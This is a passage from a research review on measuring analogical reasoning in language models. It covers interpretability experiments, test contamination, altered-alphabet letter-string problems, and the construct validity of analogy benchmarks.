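Lee and colleagues studied how three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5) complete sentences like "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to". They built 50,000 analogies from AnalogyKB and filtered them separately for each model. To make sure a wrong answer didn't come from missing knowledge, they checked that the model could answer when told the relation, as in "The author of 1984 is". They also removed analogies that the model could complete when "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair was left out. From the rest, they took 500 that the model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

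Each model completed at least 500 analogies that it could not complete from the third word alone, so its success on those analogies depended on the first pair. The sample doesn't show how common such cases are, because Lee and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

They then blocked attention from the last token, where the model predicts the answer, to one earlier word at a time. Blocking "Persuasion" made little difference, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers noticeably lowered accuracy. By those layers, the vector for "Jane Austen" seems to hold the information the model needs from the first pair. This method shows which positions the model needs information from, but it doesn't identify that information.

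To read the information in a word's vector, Lee and colleagues copied the vector into a second prompt and had the model describe it. With prompts about the word itself, the descriptions were about equally good whether or not the model had completed the analogy correctly. With prompts about the relation, the model named the relation much less often for analogies it had got wrong. So when a model failed, it usually still had facts about Jane Austen but often lacked the relation "author of".

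One weakness of this method is that the second prompt also contained the other word of the pair, so the model might have worked out the relation from the two words instead of from the copied vector. But that could have happened in both right and wrong cases, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

Next, Lee and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers for the author, composer and official language relations. They first replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy that the model had completed correctly. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector for the second word into the position of "as", which links the two pairs. The table shows the outcomes for each model's wrong answers, in percent.

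| Model | Corrected by new pair | Corrected by copied vector | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 38.4 | 23.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.6 | 19.7 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3 | 17.5 | 50.2 |

Lee and colleagues copied vectors only for the errors that the new pair had not corrected. For Llama 2, these were 67.7% of all errors. Copying vectors corrected 25.9% of them, or 17.5% of all the model's errors.

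Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of two separate problems. Sometimes the model fails to extract the relation from the first pair, and sometimes it has the relation but fails to apply it to the second. They contrast this with earlier research suggesting that, for people, finding the relation is the hard part and applying it is fairly easy.

These changes can correct an answer, but why they do so is less certain. Lee and colleagues report the copied-vector results for whichever combination of layers worked best, which makes the figures higher than if they had chosen the layers in advance. Any disturbance at the position where the vector is copied in may also correct some wrong answers, so copying in a vector from an unrelated pair would show how much of the gain depends on the relation. Between 38% and 50% of the errors remained after both steps.

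### Aligning two stories

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of mapping in instruction-tuned versions of the same model families. The models were given a story and had to choose which of two others was analogous to it. The wrong choice shared many nouns with the original story, while the right one shared its structure but few of its words. In one example, water and a house in the original correspond to air and lungs in the analogous story.

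A simple classifier trained on Qwen's internal activations told the two kinds of story apart with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. This is weak evidence that the model represents analogical structure. Only the wrong stories repeated nouns from the original, so the classifier could have succeeded by detecting repeated words. Even if it did detect structure, that would show only that the activations contained the information, not that the model used it to choose.

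Their second measure is harder to explain by shared words. For each token in one story, they found the token in the other with the most similar vector, and counted a match only if each was the other's closest. The alignment score is

number of mutual matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

When the model chose correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the one that shared its nouns. When the model chose wrongly, the original mostly aligned better with the story that shared its nouns, but by a much smaller margin. Shared words alone would have made the wrong story align better in both cases.

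This comes closer to structure-mapping than anything in the four-term experiments, since it involves many correspondences at once. But the score counts matches one token at a time and doesn't measure whether they form a consistent system of relations. The evidence is also only correlational, so the alignment may produce the right choice, or both may result from the model having understood the stories. Distinguishing these would require disrupting the alignment inside the model and seeing whether its choice changed.

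## Contaminated test items and altered problems

Even a question that word association can't answer is poor evidence of reasoning if the model was trained on the answer. Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. It was a minor worry in 2013, when researchers computed word vectors from news text and wrote the analogy questions separately. Language models are now trained on text from across the web, which may include published test files. An experimenter can keep BATS out of the fine-tuning data but usually can't find out whether the model's developer had already trained on it, so researchers can no longer assume that a published set is held out.

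### What is known about the word-analogy sets

Anyone can download the Google set and BATS, so large models have probably trained on copies of them. The effect on scores is harder to judge because models also learn capitals and plurals from ordinary text. Training on the test files would help most on questions with several sensible answers, because the files show which one the scorer accepts.

The SAT questions are better protected. According to Webb and colleagues, the file isn't public and has gone to a fairly small number of researchers. But old admission-test questions circulate in practice books and on tutoring websites. The other three word-analogy sets that Webb's group gave to GPT-3 are in a downloadable supplement to a journal article. The group thought web scrapers were unlikely to have collected it.

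The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, point out that many researchers can't access GPT-3's data, and that even with access it would be nearly impossible to rule out every variant of a problem. Another method is to give the model part of an item and see whether it supplies the rest. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the first pair of each question and found no sign that it had memorised the others. Supplying the missing pairs would have been strong evidence of memorisation, since nothing about wing:air leads to flipper:water in particular, but failing to supply them is weaker evidence against it, because a model may recognise an answer that it can't recite. The method also works poorly for BATS, where each first pair goes with 49 different second pairs.

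Experimenters can also compare models whose training data ends before a test's publication with models whose data ends after it, or write new items by the same method and see whether scores fall.

### Memorised answers and familiar formats

New items rule out memorised answers, but the model may still be familiar with the format. Letter-string problems illustrate the difference between remembering an answer and knowing a format. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced them in the 1980s to study analogy with as little outside knowledge as possible. In a typical problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver must change ijk in the same way.

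Webb and colleagues wrote their own letter-string problems, so GPT-3 can't have memorised the answers. They acknowledged that some webpages discuss similar problems, but when they asked GPT-3 about these, its replies showed no knowledge of them. Hodel and West later asked ChatGPT for an example of such a problem and got several. They call this circumstantial evidence that GPT-3 had trained on similar problems, because ChatGPT had trained on more data than GPT-3.

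Familiarity with a format undermines a test less than memorised answers do, because a student who has practised SAT analogies still has to solve the new ones. But familiarity matters for Webb and colleagues' claim that GPT-3 could solve unfamiliar kinds of problem without training. A model whose training data included many letter-string problems might have stored the rule "move the last letter on by one", much as a model trained on BATS could store forty rules.

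### The same problem in a new alphabet

An altered-problem test changes a problem's surface details but keeps the required reasoning the same. A solver that uses a general rule should do about as well as before, while one that relies on similarity to past examples should do worse. The test works only if the change doesn't make the problem harder in some other way. Experimenters therefore also give the altered problems to people, and check separately that the model understands the change.

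Researchers usually alter letter-string problems by reordering the alphabet and showing the solver the new order. Hodel and West's version begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, r. The table shows the same problem in both alphabets, using letters from the same positions.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Permuted alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | abc → abd | xyl → xyk |
| Question | ijk → ? | tnj → ? |
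| Answer most people prefer | ijl | tnr |
| Literal answer | ijd | tnk |

In both versions the last letter changes to the one after it. In the permuted alphabet k comes after l, and r comes after j, so the answer is tnr. The literal answer comes from a different rule, "replace the last letter with k". Petersen and colleagues describe such rules as valid, but experimenters usually count the answers as wrong. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet by mistake would see the change from l to k as a move to the previous letter, and would answer tni.

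### GPT-3 and its critics

Webb and colleagues gave letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. The problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, repairing a letter that was out of place, and sorting. Some also had up to three complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed order. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the students. Problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3 (a correlation of 0.70 across 41 problem types).

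Webb and colleagues also invented the digit matrix, a grid of numbers with the last one missing, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a picture-based intelligence test. If the rows are 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 ?, the answer is 9. GPT-3 beat the average score of 40 students on these too. Students did clearly better than GPT-3 at matching stories with the same causal structure. From these results and those on word analogies, the researchers concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it to have.

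Hodel and West replied that the tests had not shown that the problems were new to GPT-3, and that a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. They gave 121 students and the same version of GPT-3 letter-string problems altered in two ways: they permuted the alphabet, and they doubled the step between letters, so that abcd became abcf instead of abce. The students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six kinds of transformation. It held up only on sorting and on removing a repeated letter, which don't require finding a new letter in the alphabet.

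Doubling the step also lowered GPT-3's accuracy on most problems in the ordinary alphabet, so the new letter order wasn't the only cause. Hodel and West's check that GPT-3 could handle the new alphabet was lenient. With single steps, GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on five of the six kinds of change.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and about 260 people recruited online. With the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3 did about as well as Webb's group had found. The new participants did better than Webb's students on the simplest problems, where GPT-3 had gained most of its lead over the students.

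Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' accuracy fell, especially with symbols. This difference shrank on harder problems. With one complication, people also did much worse with symbols, and with three complications they solved only 26% of the problems.

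Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. They moved the blank to a random position, or they replaced the digits with symbols and left out problems that depend on numerical order. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Replacing every digit made almost no difference to the models' scores, so they can't have been relying on familiar numbers. Moving the blank lowered their scores by 33 points. The position may have mattered so much because language models learn to predict the next thing in a text, which is the answer when the blank comes last. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank in all nine positions, so it had not misunderstood the layout.

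The evidence from stories is weaker because there were only 18. GPT-4 chose the right story all 18 times when it came first and 13 times when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often followed the original sentence by sentence, so they rewrote it to remove that clue. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 14 points and people's by about 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People had evidently used the clue too.

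### Does a new alphabet test analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, responded to Hodel and West and to an early version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a permuted alphabet also tests counting, which language models were known to do badly, because the solver must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. To separate counting from analogical reasoning, they tested GPT-4 with and without letting it write and run code.

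GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but much worse when it couldn't. It wrote short programs to look up the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to. Based on the published error counts, GPT-4 with code correctly answered 40 out of 60 problems with single steps and 30 out of 60 with double steps.

Contamination doesn't explain GPT-4's performance on Hodel and West's alphabet. They had already published it, but GPT-4 did just as well with a new alphabet. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before Hodel and West published theirs, scored about the same as the newer version when neither used code.

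However, some of the gain may have come from GPT-4 writing out its reasoning, which it could do in the version with code. In the version without code, the instructions told it to give only the answer. The results on problems that extended a sequence by a double step do favour the counting explanation. GPT-4 got nine out of ten of these problems wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the step.

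The averages also hide large differences between kinds of problem. With code, GPT-4 made one mistake in 20 problems in which the last letter moves forward, but it got all 20 repair problems wrong. In 16 of the repair problems, its answer fitted a valid alternative rule.

Lewis and Mitchell replied that one can see that r comes after j without knowing that j is the eleventh letter. Their separate check supports this. Given a new alphabet, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time even where the order had changed. Difficulty with counting therefore explains errors on Hodel and West's double-step problems better than errors on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems. Still, naming the next letter on request is easier than inferring and applying the "next letter" rule without writing anything down.

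The two sides still disagree about whether code is a fair aid, like pencil and paper, or does part of the work the problem was meant to test. Lewis and Mitchell say that Hofstadter's problems were never supposed to depend on arithmetic, while Webb and colleagues say that a test of analogy shouldn't depend on an unrelated weakness. Difficulty with counting also doesn't obviously explain why moving the blank in a digit matrix hurt performance so much.

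### Children and unfamiliar symbols

If permuted alphabets were hard in themselves, children should struggle with them. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave very simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. Each person solved five problems in the Latin alphabet, then matching problems in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. The table shows accuracy in percent.

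| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, and all four fell well behind them with symbols. (The list of symbols printed in the paper doesn't fit three of its five answers. Since adults scored 89%, they must have seen a correct list, and the models probably did too.)

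In follow-up tests of each rule by itself, Stevenson and colleagues found that the models had no trouble repeating letters or symbols in any alphabet. With symbols, they had trouble moving back one place or forward two. Petersen and colleagues see failures on new alphabets as a sign of problems with retrieval, abstraction and rerepresentation. The models' success with repetition suggests a narrower difficulty with using an order they have only just read. Poor knowledge of the order can't be the whole explanation, because Claude could name neighbouring symbols about as well as neighbouring letters and still did worse on the symbol analogies.

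The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, so the study shows what they could do without working through a problem first. They may have been able to do much more with room to reason.

### Word meanings turned into symbols

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) introduces new problems that depend on word meanings, which makes them more relevant to word analogies. In one, "horse" is paired with four asterisks, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two exclamation marks. The solver must infer that the number of symbols is the number of legs and that asterisks mean mammals, so "human" should get two asterisks. The words are ordinary, but their pairing with symbols is very unlikely to be in any training data.

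Across the four versions of this task, Claude 3 Opus did about as well as the 62 students. GPT-4 did better than the students when the symbols stood for two non-numerical properties, such as sex and generation in a family, but GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% when the number of symbols mattered. GPT-4 also failed a simpler test of whether it could produce the right number of characters, which supports Webb and colleagues' view that weak counting can hide an ability to reason by analogy.

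A second experiment, with 132 other students, supports the critics. In the basic version, "square" goes with CCC, "rectangle" with ccc and "circle" with CC, and the solver must find the symbols for "oval" (cc). GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B did about as well as people. But when Musker and colleagues removed the words, people and GPT-4 still got about 90% right, so solvers don't need to understand the words to solve the basic version.

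Scrambling the order of the lines lowered the models' scores but not people's. Replacing the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", lowered the models' scores much more than people's. People mostly ignored the words and followed the symbols. In a version where the symbols alone were not enough to solve the problem, Claude and people both scored about 70%, while GPT-4 and Llama scored about 35%.

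Musker and colleagues suggest that the 2022 claims about GPT-3 were premature, because GPT-3 did poorly on their tasks. However, they tested an earlier version than the one behind those claims, and Webb's group had found the later version better overall.

### Models that reason before answering

All of these failures come from models released between 2022 and 2024, which mostly answered without working through the problem first. Newer models usually reason in writing before answering, and many can run code. GPT-4 with code already solved 19 of 20 problems that moved the last letter forward, so the earlier failures are weak evidence that current models still fail on permuted alphabets. Reviews can give the impression that they do. For example, *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) cites the results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as its evidence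 on altered letter strings.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests small open models on letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, the models mostly solved problems that move the last letter forward, but still had more trouble moving the first letter back. On those harder problems, a version of Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. A low score in a new alphabet may therefore partly reflect a rule that is hard in any alphabet.

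*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tested two early reasoning models on text versions of Raven-style matrices. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 17.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 80.6% to 23.2% for DeepSeek R1 when the problems were longer, used a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what each picture showed. These changes made the task harder as well as less familiar, so the fall doesn't show that the models had relied on familiar problems.

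### An altered version of a word-analogy set

Results on letter strings don't necessarily apply to words. Webb and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code did well on letter strings but scored close to chance on a set of word analogies. Lewis and Mitchell altered three of the four kinds of problem in Webb and colleagues' study but left out the word analogies. They reasoned that language models solve these easily, probably because of how they represent words. That reason is convincing for plurals and verb endings but much weaker for relations of meaning, where the offsets between word vectors are barely consistent.

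Jones and colleagues altered word analogies by changing the incorrect answer options, and Johnson and colleagues did so by removing the first pair, but both kept the original words. Musker's tasks use familiar words in an unfamiliar kind of problem. A fully altered version of BATS would keep the relations but replace the words and facts.

Word-form analogies are easy to build from invented parts. Petersen already uses a made-up verb, "zoop", and an experimenter could invent the ending too, as in blick:blickom::zoop:? (zoopom). Models would probably solve such items easily, since copying an ending is much like the repetition that Stevenson's models managed in every alphabet.

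Experimenters could test analogies that depend on world knowledge by supplying invented facts. For example, a prompt could state that Velm is the capital of Orsa and Tarn its main port, and that Pell is the capital of Drune and Quill its main port. The answer to Orsa:Velm::Drune:? is then Pell, and the answer to Orsa:Tarn::Drune:? is Quill. No model can have memorised either answer, and only the first pair in each question shows whether the capital or the port is wanted, so the two questions together rule out both contamination and the association shortcut.

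SAT questions are harder to alter because their relations are so specific. Few pairs apart from wing:air and flipper:water link a limb to what an animal moves through. To make a new pair, a test writer would have to invent a word, such as "dravel" for a limb an animal uses to move through sand. The writer would then have to define the words in the wrong options too, so that the answer isn't the only option with a definition.

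The dispute about counting also applies to these sets, because they require reading and remembering invented facts. A separate question, such as "What is the capital of Drune?", would show whether the model had taken in the facts. People should answer the same items, and the models should answer them both with and without written reasoning. The experimenter should also generate new names for every test, since published names could end up in the next model's training data.

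## Whether scores on different tests agree

A word-analogy test with invented facts, tempting wrong answers and no contamination could still measure something other than analogical reasoning, such as skill at reading definitions. Researchers can check for this by giving the same models several tests and seeing which scores correlate, which assesses convergent and discriminant validity.

### Separating an ability from the way it is tested

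Two analogy tests can agree for reasons unrelated to analogy. If both are multiple-choice, for example, a model that handles multiple-choice questions well will do well on both. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore treats every test as a combination of a trait, what the tester wants to measure, and a method, which covers the format and scoring. To separate the two, a tester has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

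For word analogies, the smallest such design measures analogy and general knowledge, each with one multiple-choice test and one open-answer test. Pairing the four tests gives six correlations.

| Tests compared | What they share | Correlation if the tests are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy with options, analogy with open answers | Trait | High |
| Knowledge with options, knowledge with open answers | Trait | High |
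| Analogy with options, knowledge with options | Method | Lower |
| Analogy with open answers, knowledge with open answers | Method | Lower |
| Analogy with options, knowledge with open answers | Neither | Lowest |
| Analogy with open answers, knowledge with options | Neither | Lowest |

For convergent evidence, Campbell and Fiske require correlations clearly above zero between tests that measure the same trait by different methods. For discriminant evidence, those correlations should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share only a method and between tests that share neither trait nor method. With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations between traits should also be the same whatever the method.

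A test can be invalid because its scores correlate too highly with those of a test of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states) correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but each correlated at .31 to .48 with the part of a general mental ability test that used a similar task. There was no reason in these scores to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

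Low agreement between tests that require producing an answer and tests that require choosing one could mean that the format distorts the scores. It could also mean that the tests measure partly different skills, since only producing an answer involves retrieval. Whether to treat the difference as an effect of format depends on what the tester wants to measure, and a tester who considers retrieval part of analogical reasoning should not dismiss it.

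### Eight models on three analogy tests

*RelBERT*, by Ushio and colleagues, reports scores that allow a rough check of convergent validity. The table shows the accuracy of eight language models, in percent, on multiple-choice versions of three analogy sets, with each model's rank in parentheses. None of the eight had the relation training that the RelBERT model received. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 are Google models further trained to follow instructions.

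| Model | SAT | BATS | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XXL | 52.4 (1) | 74.7 (2) | 16.3 (2) |
| Flan-UL2 | 50.0 (2) | 74.9 (1) | 13.4 (4) |
| OPT-30B | 47.1 (3) | 71.5 (3) | 10.5 (6) |
| GPT-J 20B | 42.8 (4) | 71.3 (4) | 10.0 (7) |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.6 (5) | 69.9 (5) | 12.1 (5) |
| GPT-2 XL | 36.9 (6) | 62.0 (6) | 8.2 (8) |
| T5-11B | 35.6 (7) | 59.9 (7) | 17.9 (1) |
| BERT-large | 32.9 (8) | 59.4 (8) | 14.1 (3) |

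Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With eight models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 8 × 63 = 504. The SAT and BATS rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/504, or .98. For SAT and SCAN, going down the table, Σd² = 1 + 4 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 4 + 36 + 25 = 88, so ρ is −.05. For BATS and SCAN, Σd² is 92 and ρ is −.10.

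Eight models are too few to establish whether these tests measure the same thing, so the correlations are only an illustration. At face value, they suggest that SAT and BATS measure nearly the same thing and SCAN measures something else. But a 95% confidence interval for the correlation between SAT and SCAN runs from roughly −.7 to .7, and adding just one model, RelBERT-large, which came first on all three sets, would raise that correlation from −.05 to .27.

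The eight models also aren't independent. Flan-T5 is a version of T5, and GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT are all causal models, which predict each word from the words before it. These three took the last three places on SCAN, but they ranked in the same order there as on SAT. Within the OPT family, both scores rise at every step as the models grow from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, from 33.7% to 47.1% on SAT and from 7.1% to 10.5% on SCAN. So the near-zero correlation comes from differences between kinds of model, and models of the same kind can still improve on both tests together.

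Some of those differences may come from the scoring. Ushio and colleagues chose the option that made the most probable sentence, but they had to calculate that probability differently for different kinds of model. For BERT, RoBERTa and the causal models, every token in the sentence counts. For T5 and the Flan models, "A is to B" is the input, and only the rest of the sentence counts. The smallest T5 got 17.0% on SCAN, well ahead of OPT-30B, but only 28.9% on the SAT questions. The model type or the scoring is a more likely reason for its lead on SCAN than a much greater ability to find distant correspondences.

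SCAN has an average of 74 options per question, so all eight models score near the bottom of the scale, where small differences decide the ranking. But the scores aren't just noise, because the question pair must have influenced the models' choices, if only through similarities between words. The options are pairs of words from the target subject, and they are the same for every question from a given mapping. A program that ignored the question pair would therefore choose the same option throughout a mapping and be right at most once per mapping, or on about 4% of the questions. All eight models were right at least twice as often.

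The .98 also calls for caution because SAT and BATS share a format and a scoring method here, and the comparison includes no test of knowledge without analogies. The agreement could reflect skill at analogy, a large vocabulary or a better language model.

### One factor behind many tests

With more than a few tests, researchers often summarise the correlations with a latent factor model, which explains many observed scores by a smaller number of unobserved abilities. The basic equation is

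x = Lf + e

Here x lists a model's scores on p tests, and f lists its levels on k underlying factors, with k smaller than p. L is a p × k table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. If SAT and SCAN both measure analogical reasoning, both should have high loadings on the same factor, and a vocabulary quiz should have a lower loading on it. With one factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of .9 and .8 should correlate at .72.

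*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme versions of this model, one in which every benchmark has its own unrelated factor and one in which a single general factor explains everything the benchmarks have in common. Published results are much closer to the second. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Using a related method, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human intelligence tests.

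Test scores can share a general factor even if models have no general ability. Krakauer points out that models are not independent draws from a population, because developers build each one to improve on the last. Later models do better than early ones on all kinds of tests, so even unrelated tests will correlate across a sample that spans several years. In Krakauer's data, the leading component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models from late 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, so the fall is at most weak evidence that newer models are more specialised.

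### How size can make unrelated tests agree

Model size can also make scores on two tests correlate, even if the tests measure unrelated skills. If larger models do better on both, so that each test correlates at .7 with size, and nothing else links the tests, their scores will correlate with each other at .7 × .7 = .49.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared how 4,395 models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and counting objects. The average correlation between tasks was .64. It fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the number of parameters, so model size explained only some of the agreement. The rest could reflect shared abilities, but also the amount and quality of training data, which the parameter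 count doesn't capture.

An ordinary factor model of these scores had one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Size predicted this factor about as well as it predicted the most size-dependent single tasks (an R² of .47), so Kearns regards it as mostly a stand-in for size. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model" that includes size explicitly:

f = w log n + u

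Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly each capability depends on size, and u is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transformed the scores to follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, because accuracy can't fall far below guessing or rise above 100%. The resulting model had three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

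Kearns says that explicitly including size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion. The results don't quite support this, because a version with the S-shaped transformation but without size had almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures that penalise needless complexity but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit.

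Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The new model had a smaller error than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average error was 1.16 compared with 1.47. The difference was not statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of it.

None of the 19 tasks is a word-analogy test, but the same correction is possible for the eight models above. Their ranking by number of parameters correlates at .65 with SAT and .70 with BATS. The partial correlation, which removes the effect of size s from the correlation between x and y, is

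(r_xy − r_xs × r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))

For SAT and BATS this gives .96, so model size explains little of their agreement in this small sample. Other aspects of a model's quality could still explain the agreement.

### Reasoning, knowledge and answer format

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of these ideas. It compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models, with the benchmarks grouped by what their makers said they measured. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. Campbell and Fiske warned about this failure, and it is the main worry for word analogies because their answers so often depend on facts and vocabulary.

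Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (.275 compared with .138). Most of the format effect came from open answers graded by another language model. Multiple-choice questions and open answers scored by exact match were harder to distinguish, which is mildly reassuring for comparisons between the two usual formats of BATS.

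A benchmark's scores can also agree more with tests of something else than with tests of what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and the correct response is to say so. Its accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did, perhaps because a model can fail by reading carelessly as well as by being biased.

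Desai and colleagues didn't control for general ability, so reasoning and knowledge may be easier to separate than their results suggest. But they published all the scores, so a useful study of analogy would need fairly little new testing. A researcher could run BATS, SCAN and a story-matching test on some of the same 53 models, then check whether scores on the three tests agree more closely with one another than with scores on the knowledge benchmarks.

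### What benchmark makers usually report

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 35.2% were compared with other benchmarks of similar abilities, and only 53.4% came with any evidence that they were valid. While 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

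Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist, which applies to analogy benchmarks with little change. Benchmark makers should first say whether by "analogy" they mean applying a known relation or finding a whole mapping, and score the two separately. They should then define the range of relations they want to cover and sample from it. BATS covers the relations its designers could find in word lists and reference works, so an average over its 40 relations has no clear meaning beyond those relations.

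Another recommendation in the checklist is to measure only the intended ability. For an analogy benchmark, this means testing separately whether the model knows the words and facts in each item. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem depends on reading and how much on logic. Raters could likewise score each analogy item for how rare its words are, how much factual knowledge it requires and how abstract its relation is. If word rarity predicted the models' errors best, the benchmark would mainly measure vocabulary.

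Analysing wrong answers would also help. Answering "hive" to tarantula:spider::bee:? suggests association, while "wasp" suggests that the model identified the general subject but missed the relation. To calculate error bars, benchmark makers should resample whole relations or mappings, because items that share one aren't independent. The checklist also includes keeping some items secret to guard against contamination.

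### Does it matter, if the scores are useful?

Someone who only wants to choose a model for a job may not need to know whether a benchmark measures analogical reasoning. If BATS scores predicted which model would write the clearest explanations for physics students, a teacher could reasonably use them to choose a model. Psychologists have long used some tests in this way.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of using reasoning scores to choose a model to fill in tax forms. This makes sense only if models with higher reasoning scores also tend to be better at filling in tax forms. Evidence that BATS or SCAN scores are related to performance on other tasks in this way appears to be missing.

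A test score can also stop predicting other abilities, and knowing why it predicted them makes it possible to tell when that will happen. If BATS scores predict good explanations only because larger models do better at both, they will not help anyone choose between two models of the same size. They also will not help once a developer trains on BATS. In the BATS-to-SCAN experiment, anyone using BATS to find the better model for distant analogies would have picked the wrong version.

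A benchmark's name also matters because, as Freiesleben points out, people who hear that a model can "reason" expect it to have the related abilities that a person would have. If BATS scores usefully predict performance on another task, that supports a statement such as "models with high BATS scores tend to write better explanations", but it doesn't justify calling the score a measure of reasoning.

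### A ladder of claims

Claims about analogy scores range from reports of results to statements about a general ability. Each claim in the table needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It scores well on these items | A stated prompt and scoring rule, and error bars |
| It would score well on similar items | New word pairs that were not in its training data |
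| It uses the relation in the first pair | Right answers when association points elsewhere, and different answers when the first pair changes |
| It can use relations that its analogy training did not cover | Tests on whole families of relations left out of that training |
| It can map one subject onto another | Unfamiliar mappings, with credit only when all the matches fit together |
| It reasons by analogy | Agreement between word, story and other analogy tests in several formats, beyond what size and knowledge explain |

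If a model's score on BATS rises from 80% to 99%, the first claim is better supported, but the last four are not.

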